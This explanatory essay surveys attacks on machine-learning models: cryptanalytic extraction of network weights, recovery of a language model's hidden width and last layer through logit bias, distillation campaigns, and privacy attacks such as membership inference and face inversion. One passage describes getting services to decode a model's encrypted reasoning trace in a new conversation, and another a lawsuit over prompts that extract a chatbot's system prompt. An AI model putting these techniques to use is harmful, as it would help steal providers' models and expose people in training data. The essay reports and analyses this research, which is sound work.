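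Their way of finding the signs could take exponential time, which restricted them to small or shallow networks. By 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues had a fast method for the signs and had demonstrated it on a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.25 million parameters, though they still used the 2020 method for the signatures. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) argues that combining the two methods wasn't enough for deep networks. In some cases, for example, the bends didn't supply enough independent equations to determine a neuron's weights. The paper fixed several such problems and reports the first complete extraction to run in polynomial time.

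### Finding the bends from labels alone

Crossing a bend usually doesn't change the label, so someone who sees only labels can't detect most bends directly. But the boundary between two labels is also made up of flat pieces, and it turns a corner where a neuron switches. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) follow the boundary until they reach such a corner. The directions of the boundary on either side of enough of these corners reveal a neuron's signature.

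*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a label-only attack, but it had to try every combination of signs in a layer, so each additional neuron doubled the work. According to Carlini and colleagues, this limited the experiments to networks with at most four neurons. Carlini and colleagues reported recovering all 935,370 parameters of a network with 832 neurons that sorted small photographs into ten categories. The earlier method would have taken about 2²⁵⁶ steps on that network.

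To find a neuron's sign, the attacker moves along the boundary in both directions from a corner and measures how far he gets before a neuron in a later layer switches. He repeats this at 100 to 1,000 corners. However, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that for trained networks, Carlini and colleagues tested this step with white-box access. Their program read the boundary's direction and each neuron's state from inside the network, so it made no measurement errors. A later version of Carlini and colleagues' paper included a fully black-box attack, but on a network whose weights the researchers had constructed rather than trained.

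Ito and colleagues found a way to get the signs from information the attacker already has. A neuron's weights help determine the boundary's direction only when the neuron is active. The attacker can therefore compare the neuron's signature with the boundary's direction on both sides of each corner to see where they are more closely related. In a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons with 50 corners each. The walking method got 337 right with the same corners. Both tests assumed that the attacker had recovered everything else perfectly.

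They then carried out the whole attack using only labels, which they believe nobody had done before on trained deep networks. The targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. If such a network takes every pixel of a standard 784-pixel digit image as an input, it has about 14,000 parameters, compared with 935,370 in the earlier experiment. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but this result is weak evidence of how often they would agree on pictures of digits.

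All of these attacks get harder as networks get deeper. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) explains that if a neuron in the previous layer is inactive near a bend, it outputs zero there, so the measurement contains no information about the weight attached to it. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single neuron that is almost always active can also stop a label-only attack. The attacker can recover that neuron's parameters directly only by seeing it switch, and the chance of seeing this falls exponentially with depth. Ito and colleagues could fill in some missing weights by using bends from the next layer.

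Other researchers are making the individual steps faster. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports speeding up a label-only attack by several orders of magnitude, including on LeNet-5, a small image network. *Normal Alignment* (2026) claims to find all the signs exactly in polynomial time. Precision may be a harder problem. According to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), existing techniques rely on recovering the signatures very accurately, which is difficult when the target rounds its calculations.

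### The last layer of a language model

A large language model continues a text by giving a score to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its last layer calculates these scores from a shorter list of internal numbers, whose length is called the model's hidden width. OpenAI and Google had kept this width secret for their commercial models, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can be recovered from the scores.

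A model might have a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of two. It calculates two internal numbers, a and b, from the prompt, then scores "free" as a, "winner" as b and "meeting" as a + b. One prompt might produce the scores (2, 1, 3) and another (1, 3, 4). The third score is always the sum of the first two, so if an outsider plotted the scores from many prompts in three dimensions, all the points would lie on a plane. The outsider could then tell that the model had calculated the three scores from only two numbers.

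The last layer generally multiplies h internal numbers by a table of weights W, with one row for each of the l tokens, to produce a vector of l scores. These score vectors lie in a space with only h dimensions, so an attacker can find h by collecting the vectors for more than h random prompts and counting how many are independent. Because of rounding errors, no vector is an exact combination of the others, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition to measure how far the vectors spread in each independent direction. The spread drops sharply after h directions.

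Carlini and colleagues tested this on six openly available models. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true width. For the sixth, the smallest version of GPT-2, they estimated 757 instead of 768 and found that the model effectively used only 757 dimensions.

The attacker can also use the same answers to recover the last layer's matrix, W, multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. In the small example, he can use the score vectors (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 4) as the two columns of his copy. The true columns are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), but both pairs span the plane that contains every possible answer. A model with the attacker's columns could therefore give the same answers by using different internal numbers. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can recover W exactly from the scores of a transformer, the usual design for language models, if it has the standard connections that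 let information skip layers.

### Getting the scores and paying for them

Commercial services didn't return a score for every token. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities, or log-probabilities, of the five most likely tokens. But it let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the scores of up to 300 tokens. By adding a large bias to four unlikely tokens, an attacker could force them into the top five with the token that was already most likely. Suppose he adds 10 to the score of "invoice" and sees a log-probability of −1 for it and −3 for the original top token. The score of "invoice" is 2 higher with the bias, so it must be 8 lower without it. He repeats this with other tokens until he has all the scores he needs.

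OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try this on five of its models and confirmed the widths they found.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

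For ada and babbage, the recovered weights were nearly identical to the real ones after the researchers corrected for the unknown matrix. They didn't extract the last layers of the other three models because they wanted to keep those weights secure. At OpenAI's request, they also didn't publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5 models.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers reported the attack, to prevent it or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities alone wouldn't have stopped it. An attacker who can still set a bias can raise it until a token becomes the model's top choice, then work out from the amount needed how far behind the token was. The best version of this took fewer than four queries per score. All the attacks in the paper depend on the bias option, so a provider could stop them by removing it, but customers who use it for legitimate purposes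 would lose it too.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this one layer, which is a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the last layer contains about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total. The width is more informative because it often correlates with a model's total size.

### What is still out of reach

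Nobody has published a way to recover all the weights of a full-size language model from its answers. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack past the last layer, because the layers before it aren't linear. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) still consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

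The attacks on ReLU networks don't carry over easily to language models. They depend on changing an input by a tiny amount and measuring the effect, but a language model's customers can only replace one token with another. Language models also contain components that these attacks can't handle, such as attention, which combines information from different parts of a text, and their interfaces round the outputs. Language models are also far bigger. LLaMA 7B has more than 5,000 times as many parameters as the 1.25-million-parameter network, and about 500,000 times as many as the networks that Ito and colleagues extracted from labels alone.

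Researchers have begun to remove some of the other restrictions. At a cryptography conference in August 2026, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues presented an extraction method for networks with non-linear activations, which may extend extraction beyond ReLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the requirement that the attacker know the architecture, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does the same for convolutional networks, which are often used for images. Even with more informative answers, recovering a deep network is still a different kind of problem from recovering the spam filter, which took five queries. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) makes this point about numerical outputs, and calls its own experiments "assisted" extraction because some stages relied on privileged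 access to the target.

A company that wants a language model's abilities may not need its weights, since it can train its own model on the first model's answers.

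## What does an owner lose when a model is copied?

A competitor can copy the four-word spam filter in two ways. He can bribe an employee to hand over the file containing the weights and threshold, or he can send the filter 100,000 ordinary emails, record which ones it blocks, and train his own filter on those decisions. The second method, training one model on another's outputs, is called distillation. It works without his ever learning that "winner" has a weight of 1.6, and his filter may end up using different words and a different formula.

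A thief with the file has the owner's exact model, including its behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. He can run it without paying, change it, or study it for weaknesses. A distiller gets none of the parameters, only an imitation that may be good on the kinds of input he asked about and poor elsewhere. In both cases the owner still has a working model but loses the advantage of being the only one who has it.

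Distillation is also an ordinary technique. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its own premium image generator into smaller versions that it released openly, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. OpenAI and other companies sell tools that let customers distil models with permission. The dispute is about developers who distil a model without permission in order to build a competing one.

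### What a copy costs

The owner of a large model has paid for data, researchers, failed experiments and computing, while a distiller pays for queries and for training the student. In 2023, Stanford researchers collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500, then spent less than $100 on computing to train a small Meta model on them. In a blind comparison, students on the project preferred answers from the resulting chatbot, Alpaca, 90 times and the OpenAI model's answers 89 times. Alpaca cost so little partly because Meta had already paid for most of its training.

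Large campaigns can also be cheap by the industry's standards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude models to MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. If each answer contained 2,000 tokens and the price was $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost 13 million × 2,000 × $15 / 1 million, or $390,000, plus a charge for the prompts.

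Customers who copy a model by querying it pay its owner for the queries, so the owner's loss doesn't come from the queries. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue, and trillions of tokens of traffic, by blocking such customers. Anthropic evidently expected to lose more from the models they would train.

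Someone who distills a model still needs a capable student model and the computers to train it. Anthropic makes this point when it argues that restricting chip exports to China also limits distillation.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, American AI companies accused others of trying to copy their models. Computer Weekly reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee the Chinese developer DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google described a single campaign that had sent its Gemini model over 100,000 requests. Anthropic gave the most detail, describing more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

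| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Stated grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive queries | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

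Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The 24,000 accounts sent fewer than 700 requests each on average. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

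This evidence is fairly specific, and Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms in some cases. But Anthropic published only an approximation of one prompt and no logs, so outsiders can't check the attributions. A company might also use Claude heavily for reasons other than distillation, such as testing a competitor's product or writing its own software. The repeated prompts make those explanations less likely for the campaigns as a whole, but they don't show how much of the data went into training.

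In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on the distillation of American models by Chinese companies. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

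Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Neither could have helped to train the original R1, which the advisory dates to early 2025. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of V3 until late 2025, so the agencies may have meant those versions and given too early an end date. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems make the lists a poor guide to which model contributed to which, but they don't refute the main charge.

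China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September as lacking factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The technique is neutral, but that doesn't address the charge about fraudulent accounts.

Critics also accuse the American companies of inconsistency. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves arguably trained on illicitly obtained material, such as pirated books. It also cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model. The Thinking Machines comparison is weaker because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights. Distillers also operate outside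 China. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* quotes a Google report from early 2026 that attributes frequent attempts to companies "all over the world" and to researchers.

### Why companies hide a model's reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually show customers only a summary of the trace, or nothing. If a model solves a difficult equation and answers "x = 7", a student model trained only on that answer has to find the method for itself. Training on the trace would also show it which methods the first model tried, where that model found a mistake, and how it checked the result.

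Anthropic calls reasoning traces the most valuable data for distillers. In the campaign it attributes to DeepSeek, the distillers prompted Claude to imagine and write down the reasoning behind a finished answer. This produces a plausible trace, though not necessarily the one that led to the answer.

Another method recovers the real trace by exploiting how services store it. A model may need its earlier reasoning later in the same conversation. To avoid keeping the trace on its own servers, the service encrypts it and sends it to the customer's program, which returns it with the next request. The customer can't read the encrypted trace, but an attacker can move it into a new conversation and ask the model to write out what it contains. The attacker doesn't need the key, and neither did the researchers who got Cylance's product to decrypt its own model.

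Independent researchers showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, dated 10 August 2026, that they could recover a model's encrypted reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, they tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. After the companies acknowledged their report, the researchers could no longer carry out the attack.

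OpenAI found others doing something similar at about the same time. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts, starting in the first week of July, to extract hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed one extraction pattern. OpenAI said that not all the attempts necessarily succeeded but, as Tom's Hardware notes, gave no success rate. It said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

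OpenAI believes that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but isn't sure that all the operators belonged to one group. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of saving the encrypted form of Claude's reasoning and getting Claude to turn it back into text in new sessions. The attribution is more credible because two companies describe similar behaviour, although both compete with Moonshot.

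Since then both companies have strengthened their protections, and Anthropic claims in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) to have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%.

### What the exact reasoning is worth to a student

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes an internal study of how much a student model gains from a teacher's hidden reasoning traces. Two copies of the same pretrained model learnt from the teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw what a customer normally sees: the final responses, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of software tools. The other had access to the exact traces.

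The students first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Afterward, the student with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. Both students then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report on the study, the student with the exact traces was then ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing OpenAI tested. With less computing, the student trained on summaries did better.

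Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* explains that this means computing used while answering. One possible explanation is that exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps only if it has room to finish. OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces may limit how much cyberattack capability a student acquires. The results support this for a distiller who does no further training or who can allow long answers. For other distillers, the summaries were at least as useful as the exact traces.

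Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, although a real attacker would then use reinforcement learning. When they added that stage, data that anyone could easily obtain from current services improved a student model's reasoning as much as full hidden reasoning traces did. They think a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough for someone to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

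Both studies found that further training reduces the value of the exact traces. Their results differ on whether any advantage remains, but one measured cybersecurity and the other reasoning. Apart from the safety argument, OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its traces secret. On present evidence, access to hidden traces seems to save a competitor some work, but a competitor with the skill and computing power for reinforcement learning can get much of the benefit without them.

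### How much of a rival's success comes from distillation?

The security agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it is weak evidence of how much the data improved their models. Anthropic makes the more moderate claim that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

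Experiments show that distillation can greatly improve a student model. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it reported training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces generated by R1. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for the same starting model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and no distillation. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek could therefore be a useful amount of data, although they make up less than 1% of the total Anthropic reported.

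Other experiments found that imitation copied much less of a model's ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the outputs rated the imitations as competitive with ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that the imitations had picked up its confident style and hardly improved at tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The researchers concluded that starting with a better model would help more than collecting more imitation data.

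These results are compatible, because distillation seems to work well when the student is already capable and the examples concentrate on one skill, such as mathematics. Most of the alleged campaigns also targeted particular skills, such as coding, reasoning and tool use. A company therefore needs a strong model of its own to make good use of such data.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the July campaign against OpenAI peaked, so most of the campaign's requests came too late for that version. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* nevertheless suggests that the campaign may have helped Moonshot to develop K3. Moonshot had denied in July that K3 was a product of distillation. The agencies say that Moonshot also used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3, which would be separate from the OpenAI campaign. Only Moonshot could measure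 the effect of the disputed data, because that would require training K3 again without it.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had stated in its V3 technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. When *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said that it hadn't intentionally added OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pretraining, but that web pages it had collected contained many of them. If so, anyone who trains on the public web does some distillation, even without intending to.

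### What the law protects

Trade secret law offers good protection for stolen weights. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, provided the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Weights on well-guarded servers should qualify until the owner publishes them.

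The same law is less helpful against distillation. It forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means", which expressly exclude reverse engineering and independent derivation, so anyone may lawfully buy a product and work out how it functions. A distiller can argue that he did this by buying answers the company was selling and learning from them. But improper means include misrepresentation, and opening thousands of accounts under false names is misrepresentation.

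An American case about insurance quotes suggests how a court might treat distillation. Compulife ran a website that gave the public life insurance quotes, one at a time. Its competitors hired someone whose program collected more than 43 million of them. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that taking so many quotes with a program could be improper even though the quotes were public. In 2024 the court upheld a finding that the competitors had misappropriated a trade secret. The comparison with distillation is inexact because enough quotes reproduced a large part of Compulife's secret database, whereas a model generates new answers and the distiller doesn't recover its weights.

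A company has a better argument for protecting hidden reasoning than ordinary answers because it can show that it tried to keep the reasoning secret by encrypting it and withholding it from everyone. In a 2025 lawsuit, OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, made a similar argument about its system prompt, the hidden instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave. It alleged that a competitor had used false credentials to gain access and had written prompts designed to make the chatbot reveal those instructions.

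Contracts are the most direct protection against distillation. The terms of use of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models, so a distiller who accepted the terms has probably broken them. These terms are hard to enforce because a company would have to prove who was behind the accounts, show how much the breach cost it, and collect damages from a firm in another country. A contract also binds only those who agree to it. Tom's Hardware reports that developers have bought logs of conversations between American models and legitimate users. The buyer of such a log may never have accepted the model owner's terms.

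American copyright law can also override a contract. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, the social media company, against Bright Data, which had collected public posts from its site. He held that X couldn't use its terms to give itself what amounted to a copyright over posts that belonged to its users. A model's owner might face the same objection, especially one like OpenAI, whose terms assign any rights in the output to the customer.

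It is doubtful that anyone holds copyright in the outputs. The US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that AI-generated material qualifies only to the extent that a human determined its expressive elements, and that writing a prompt usually isn't enough. Two months later, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author. Copyright in the weights is doubtful for the same reason, because a training algorithm calculates them. The cost of training doesn't help, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort alone doesn't earn copyright. Copyright can protect the training program, because people write it.

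Even if an owner had copyright in the outputs, the distiller could claim fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. AI companies rely on this rule to defend their own training. In June 2025, a federal judge accepted the defence for Anthropic's training on books it had bought, but not for the pirated books it had kept in a library. That February, a court in Delaware had rejected the defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where Ross had trained a legal search tool on summaries from a competing service. The court ruled against Ross partly because the tool would compete in the same market, and Ross appealed. An AI company could use the court's reasoning against distillers, but publishers could also use it against AI companies.

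Because private claims are so uncertain, American companies have turned to the government. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that by July their complaints had led Trump administration officials to threaten sanctions. Officials could impose sanctions without settling who owns a model's answers, but they would still need to identify which company did the copying.

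### When somebody takes the files

The law treats an insider very differently. Between 2022 and 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied text from internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded them to a personal account. During this time he was also working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets.

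Ding took thousands of pages about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models, rather than a model's weights. Such documents might be worth more to a competitor than any one model, because they could help it train many. An insider like Ding can also get around security measures without breaking any encryption, because he already has permission to read the files.

Weights have leaked as well. In early 2023, Meta gave its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta couldn't get them back. A company that discovers a distillation campaign can block the accounts and keep the distiller from querying its next model, but it can't disable leaked weights that other people have already downloaded.

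*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, lists 38 ways an attacker might steal weights, including bribery, break-ins and flaws in software. The researchers defined five levels of security, from a first level that could stop amateurs to a fifth that could stop most attacks by the most capable states, even top-priority ones. They thought reaching the fifth level would take years and require help from governments. For the near term, they recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and preparing for insider threats.

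Anthropic adopted several measures of this kind in May 2025, when it introduced a stricter security standard for its most capable model. These included requiring a second person's approval for sensitive access and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

Limiting the outflow works because weights take up a lot of space. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. An attacker who could send out only 10 gigabytes a day without raising an alarm would need 200 days to steal it. The same limit can't stop distillation, because the 26 billion tokens in the earlier example would fill only about 100 gigabytes as text and would leave through the connection the company uses to serve its customers.

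## How can a leaked model expose the people in its training data?

Training fits a model's weights to particular records, so the weights depend slightly on each one. If the owner of the four-word filter removed one email about an invoice from the training data and retrained the filter, the weight of "invoice" might change from −0.9 to −0.89. Nobody could reconstruct the email from that difference, but a larger filter can reveal more. If it has a feature for every word in its training mail, a feature for a rare surname shows that the name appeared in somebody's email, even if the feature's weight is close to zero. Dropping rare features, as Lowd and Meek did, would hide most such names.

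An attacker may want to know whether a particular record was in the training data, what the records with a given label look like, or what the data were like as a whole. The attacker may also be able to recover passages of the training text word for word from a language model.

### Testing for a known record

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's record tests whether it was in the model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain illness, anyone who could show that a man's record was in the training data would learn his diagnosis. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) say in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that in most cases membership alone isn't a serious privacy risk. Researchers mainly use the test to estimate how much else a model might leak.

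In the simplest version, the attacker computes the model's loss on the record. For a classifier, this is usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The example filter gives the prize email a 0.86 probability of being spam, so its loss on that email is −ln 0.86 ≈ 0.15. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss is some evidence that the email was among them. *Parameters or Privacy* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which a model fits its training data perfectly and the attacker can identify members by looking for a loss of zero.

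A low loss could also mean that the email was easy to classify. A stronger attack therefore compares the email's loss in the leaked model with its loss in reference models, which the attacker trains, some with the email and some without it. If the prize email typically has a loss of 0.9 in models trained without it and 0.2 in models trained with it, a loss of 0.15 in the leaked model suggests that the email was in its training data. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) works this way.

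### Digits stored in the model

Some models contain training records outright. Tramèr and colleagues studied one such type, kernel logistic regression, which scores an input x for each label i by comparing it with stored examples:

scoreᵢ = Σ αᵢᵣ K(x, xᵣ) + βᵢ, summed over the stored examples xᵣ

K measures how similar the input is to a stored example, and each α is a weight. The stored examples come from the training data, so anyone who steals the model file can read them.

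Tramèr and colleagues showed that a customer could recover stored training examples as well. They trained a model on handwritten digits and had it store 20 images of 64 pixels each. They then used the equation-solving attack described earlier, but treated the pixels of the stored images as unknowns along with the weights, which gave 1,490 unknowns. Each answer contained ten probabilities, so they needed about 5,000 queries to collect 50,000 equations. The attack started from random pixels and produced recognisable copies of individual training images.

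In the first test, the attacker knew how many images the model stored. In the second, the model stored all 1,257 of its training images, and the attacker looked for only ten. The attacker got blurry digits that resembled the average training image for each label instead of any one person's handwriting.

No prediction service offered kernel logistic regression at the time. Support vector machines, which are more common, can also keep training records as part of the model, but most neural networks don't store them as directly.

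### Forty faces

In model inversion, which doesn't need stored records, the attacker picks a label and searches for the input that maximises the model's probability for that label. In a face recogniser, each label stands for one person. The attacker can start with an arbitrary image and keep changing its pixels to raise the probability of that person's label, until a face appears.

Fredrikson and colleagues had used model inversion to reconstruct faces from a model trained on photographs of 40 people. Reconstructing one recognisable face through queries alone took about 20,600 queries, so all 40 would take around 800,000. Tramèr and colleagues first used 41,216 queries to extract a copy of the model, whose probabilities differed from the original's by about 0.001. They then ran the inversion on the copy, with no further queries, and recovered all 40 faces. The results looked the same as those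 obtained using the original model's parameters.

By these figures, extraction takes fewer queries than direct inversion once the attacker wants more than two faces. It was also somewhat faster, taking about 10 hours of calculation and under an hour of queries, compared with 16 hours for direct inversion. The owner can't observe the search for faces, because it runs on the attacker's computer. The paper also gives 41,216 as the number of equations. If that is right, the attack needed far fewer than 41,216 queries, since each answer contained 40 probabilities.

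Inversion recovers what the model associates most strongly with a label, which isn't necessarily a training record. Inverting the four-word filter, for example, would produce the message "free winner", which scores 2.8 but which perhaps nobody ever sent. The faces were recognisable because every photograph under a label showed the same person, but they weren't copies of particular photographs. The attack is therefore most dangerous when a label stands for one person, although if the labels were only numbers, the attacker would still have to find out whose faces they were.

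### Facts about the whole training set

Property inference concerns the training data as a whole. If a company trained a spam filter on its employees' mail and the filter gave "redundancy" a strongly negative weight, an outsider could guess that legitimate mail at the company often discussed job cuts, without knowing who wrote any of it.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that estimates the mix of data sources used to fine-tune a language model, meaning to train an existing model further. The attack compares the model's weights before and after fine-tuning, and blends the two sets to approximate the stages of training in between. In the best results, the estimated share of each source was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, two older language models. The attack needs both sets of weights, so a customer who could only send queries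 couldn't carry it out.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a related method that uses a model's released weights to pick documents similar to its training data from a large collection of text. A model trained on those documents sometimes performed nearly as well as the original. The documents may not be the ones the developer used, and according to the paper, how much training data someone could extract from open weights is unknown.

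### Do the parameters reveal more than the answers?

For membership inference, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that they don't. Training involves some randomness, so the same data can lead to different parameters. Sablayrolles and colleagues assumed that the probability of ending up with parameters θ is proportional to

e^(−L(θ)/T)

where L(θ) is the total loss on the training records and T sets how random the training is. Under this assumption, a record affects the probability of θ only through its own loss. An attacker who knows that loss therefore learns nothing more by inspecting θ. For a given set of other training records, the probability that the record was a member is

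P(member) = σ((τ − ℓ)/T + ln(λ/(1 − λ)))

Here σ is the logistic function, ℓ is the record's loss in the target model, τ is its typical loss in models trained without it, and λ is the probability of membership before the test. The attacker then averages over the possible sets of other records. Suppose T is 1, λ is 0.5 and τ is 1.0. A loss of 0.2 raises the probability of membership from 50% to σ(0.8), or 69%, while a loss of 1.0 leaves it unchanged.

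Suri and colleagues object that developers don't normally train models that way. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, changes the weights in sizeable steps, each based on a small batch of records. They derived the best membership test for this kind of training, under their own assumptions about the shape of the loss near its minimum. Besides the record's loss, the test uses how strongly the record would pull the weights and whether the other training records would pull them in the same direction. To run it, an attacker needs the model's parameters and training hyperparameters such as the step size.

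The Inverse Hessian Attack is based on this result. The table compares it with LiRA on small models, showing the share of members that each attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. Random guessing would identify 1% of members.

| Training data | LiRA, using losses | Inverse Hessian Attack, using parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | 4.70% | 13.69% |
| Digits, odd or even | 2.77% | 2.61% |
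| Images of clothing | 2.98% | 4.06% |

The parameters helped considerably on the purchase records but hardly at all on the images. The new attack also assumed that the attacker knew every training record except the one in question, which is a large advantage. It did much worse without this knowledge, and Suri and colleagues recommend it for auditing a model instead of attacking one.

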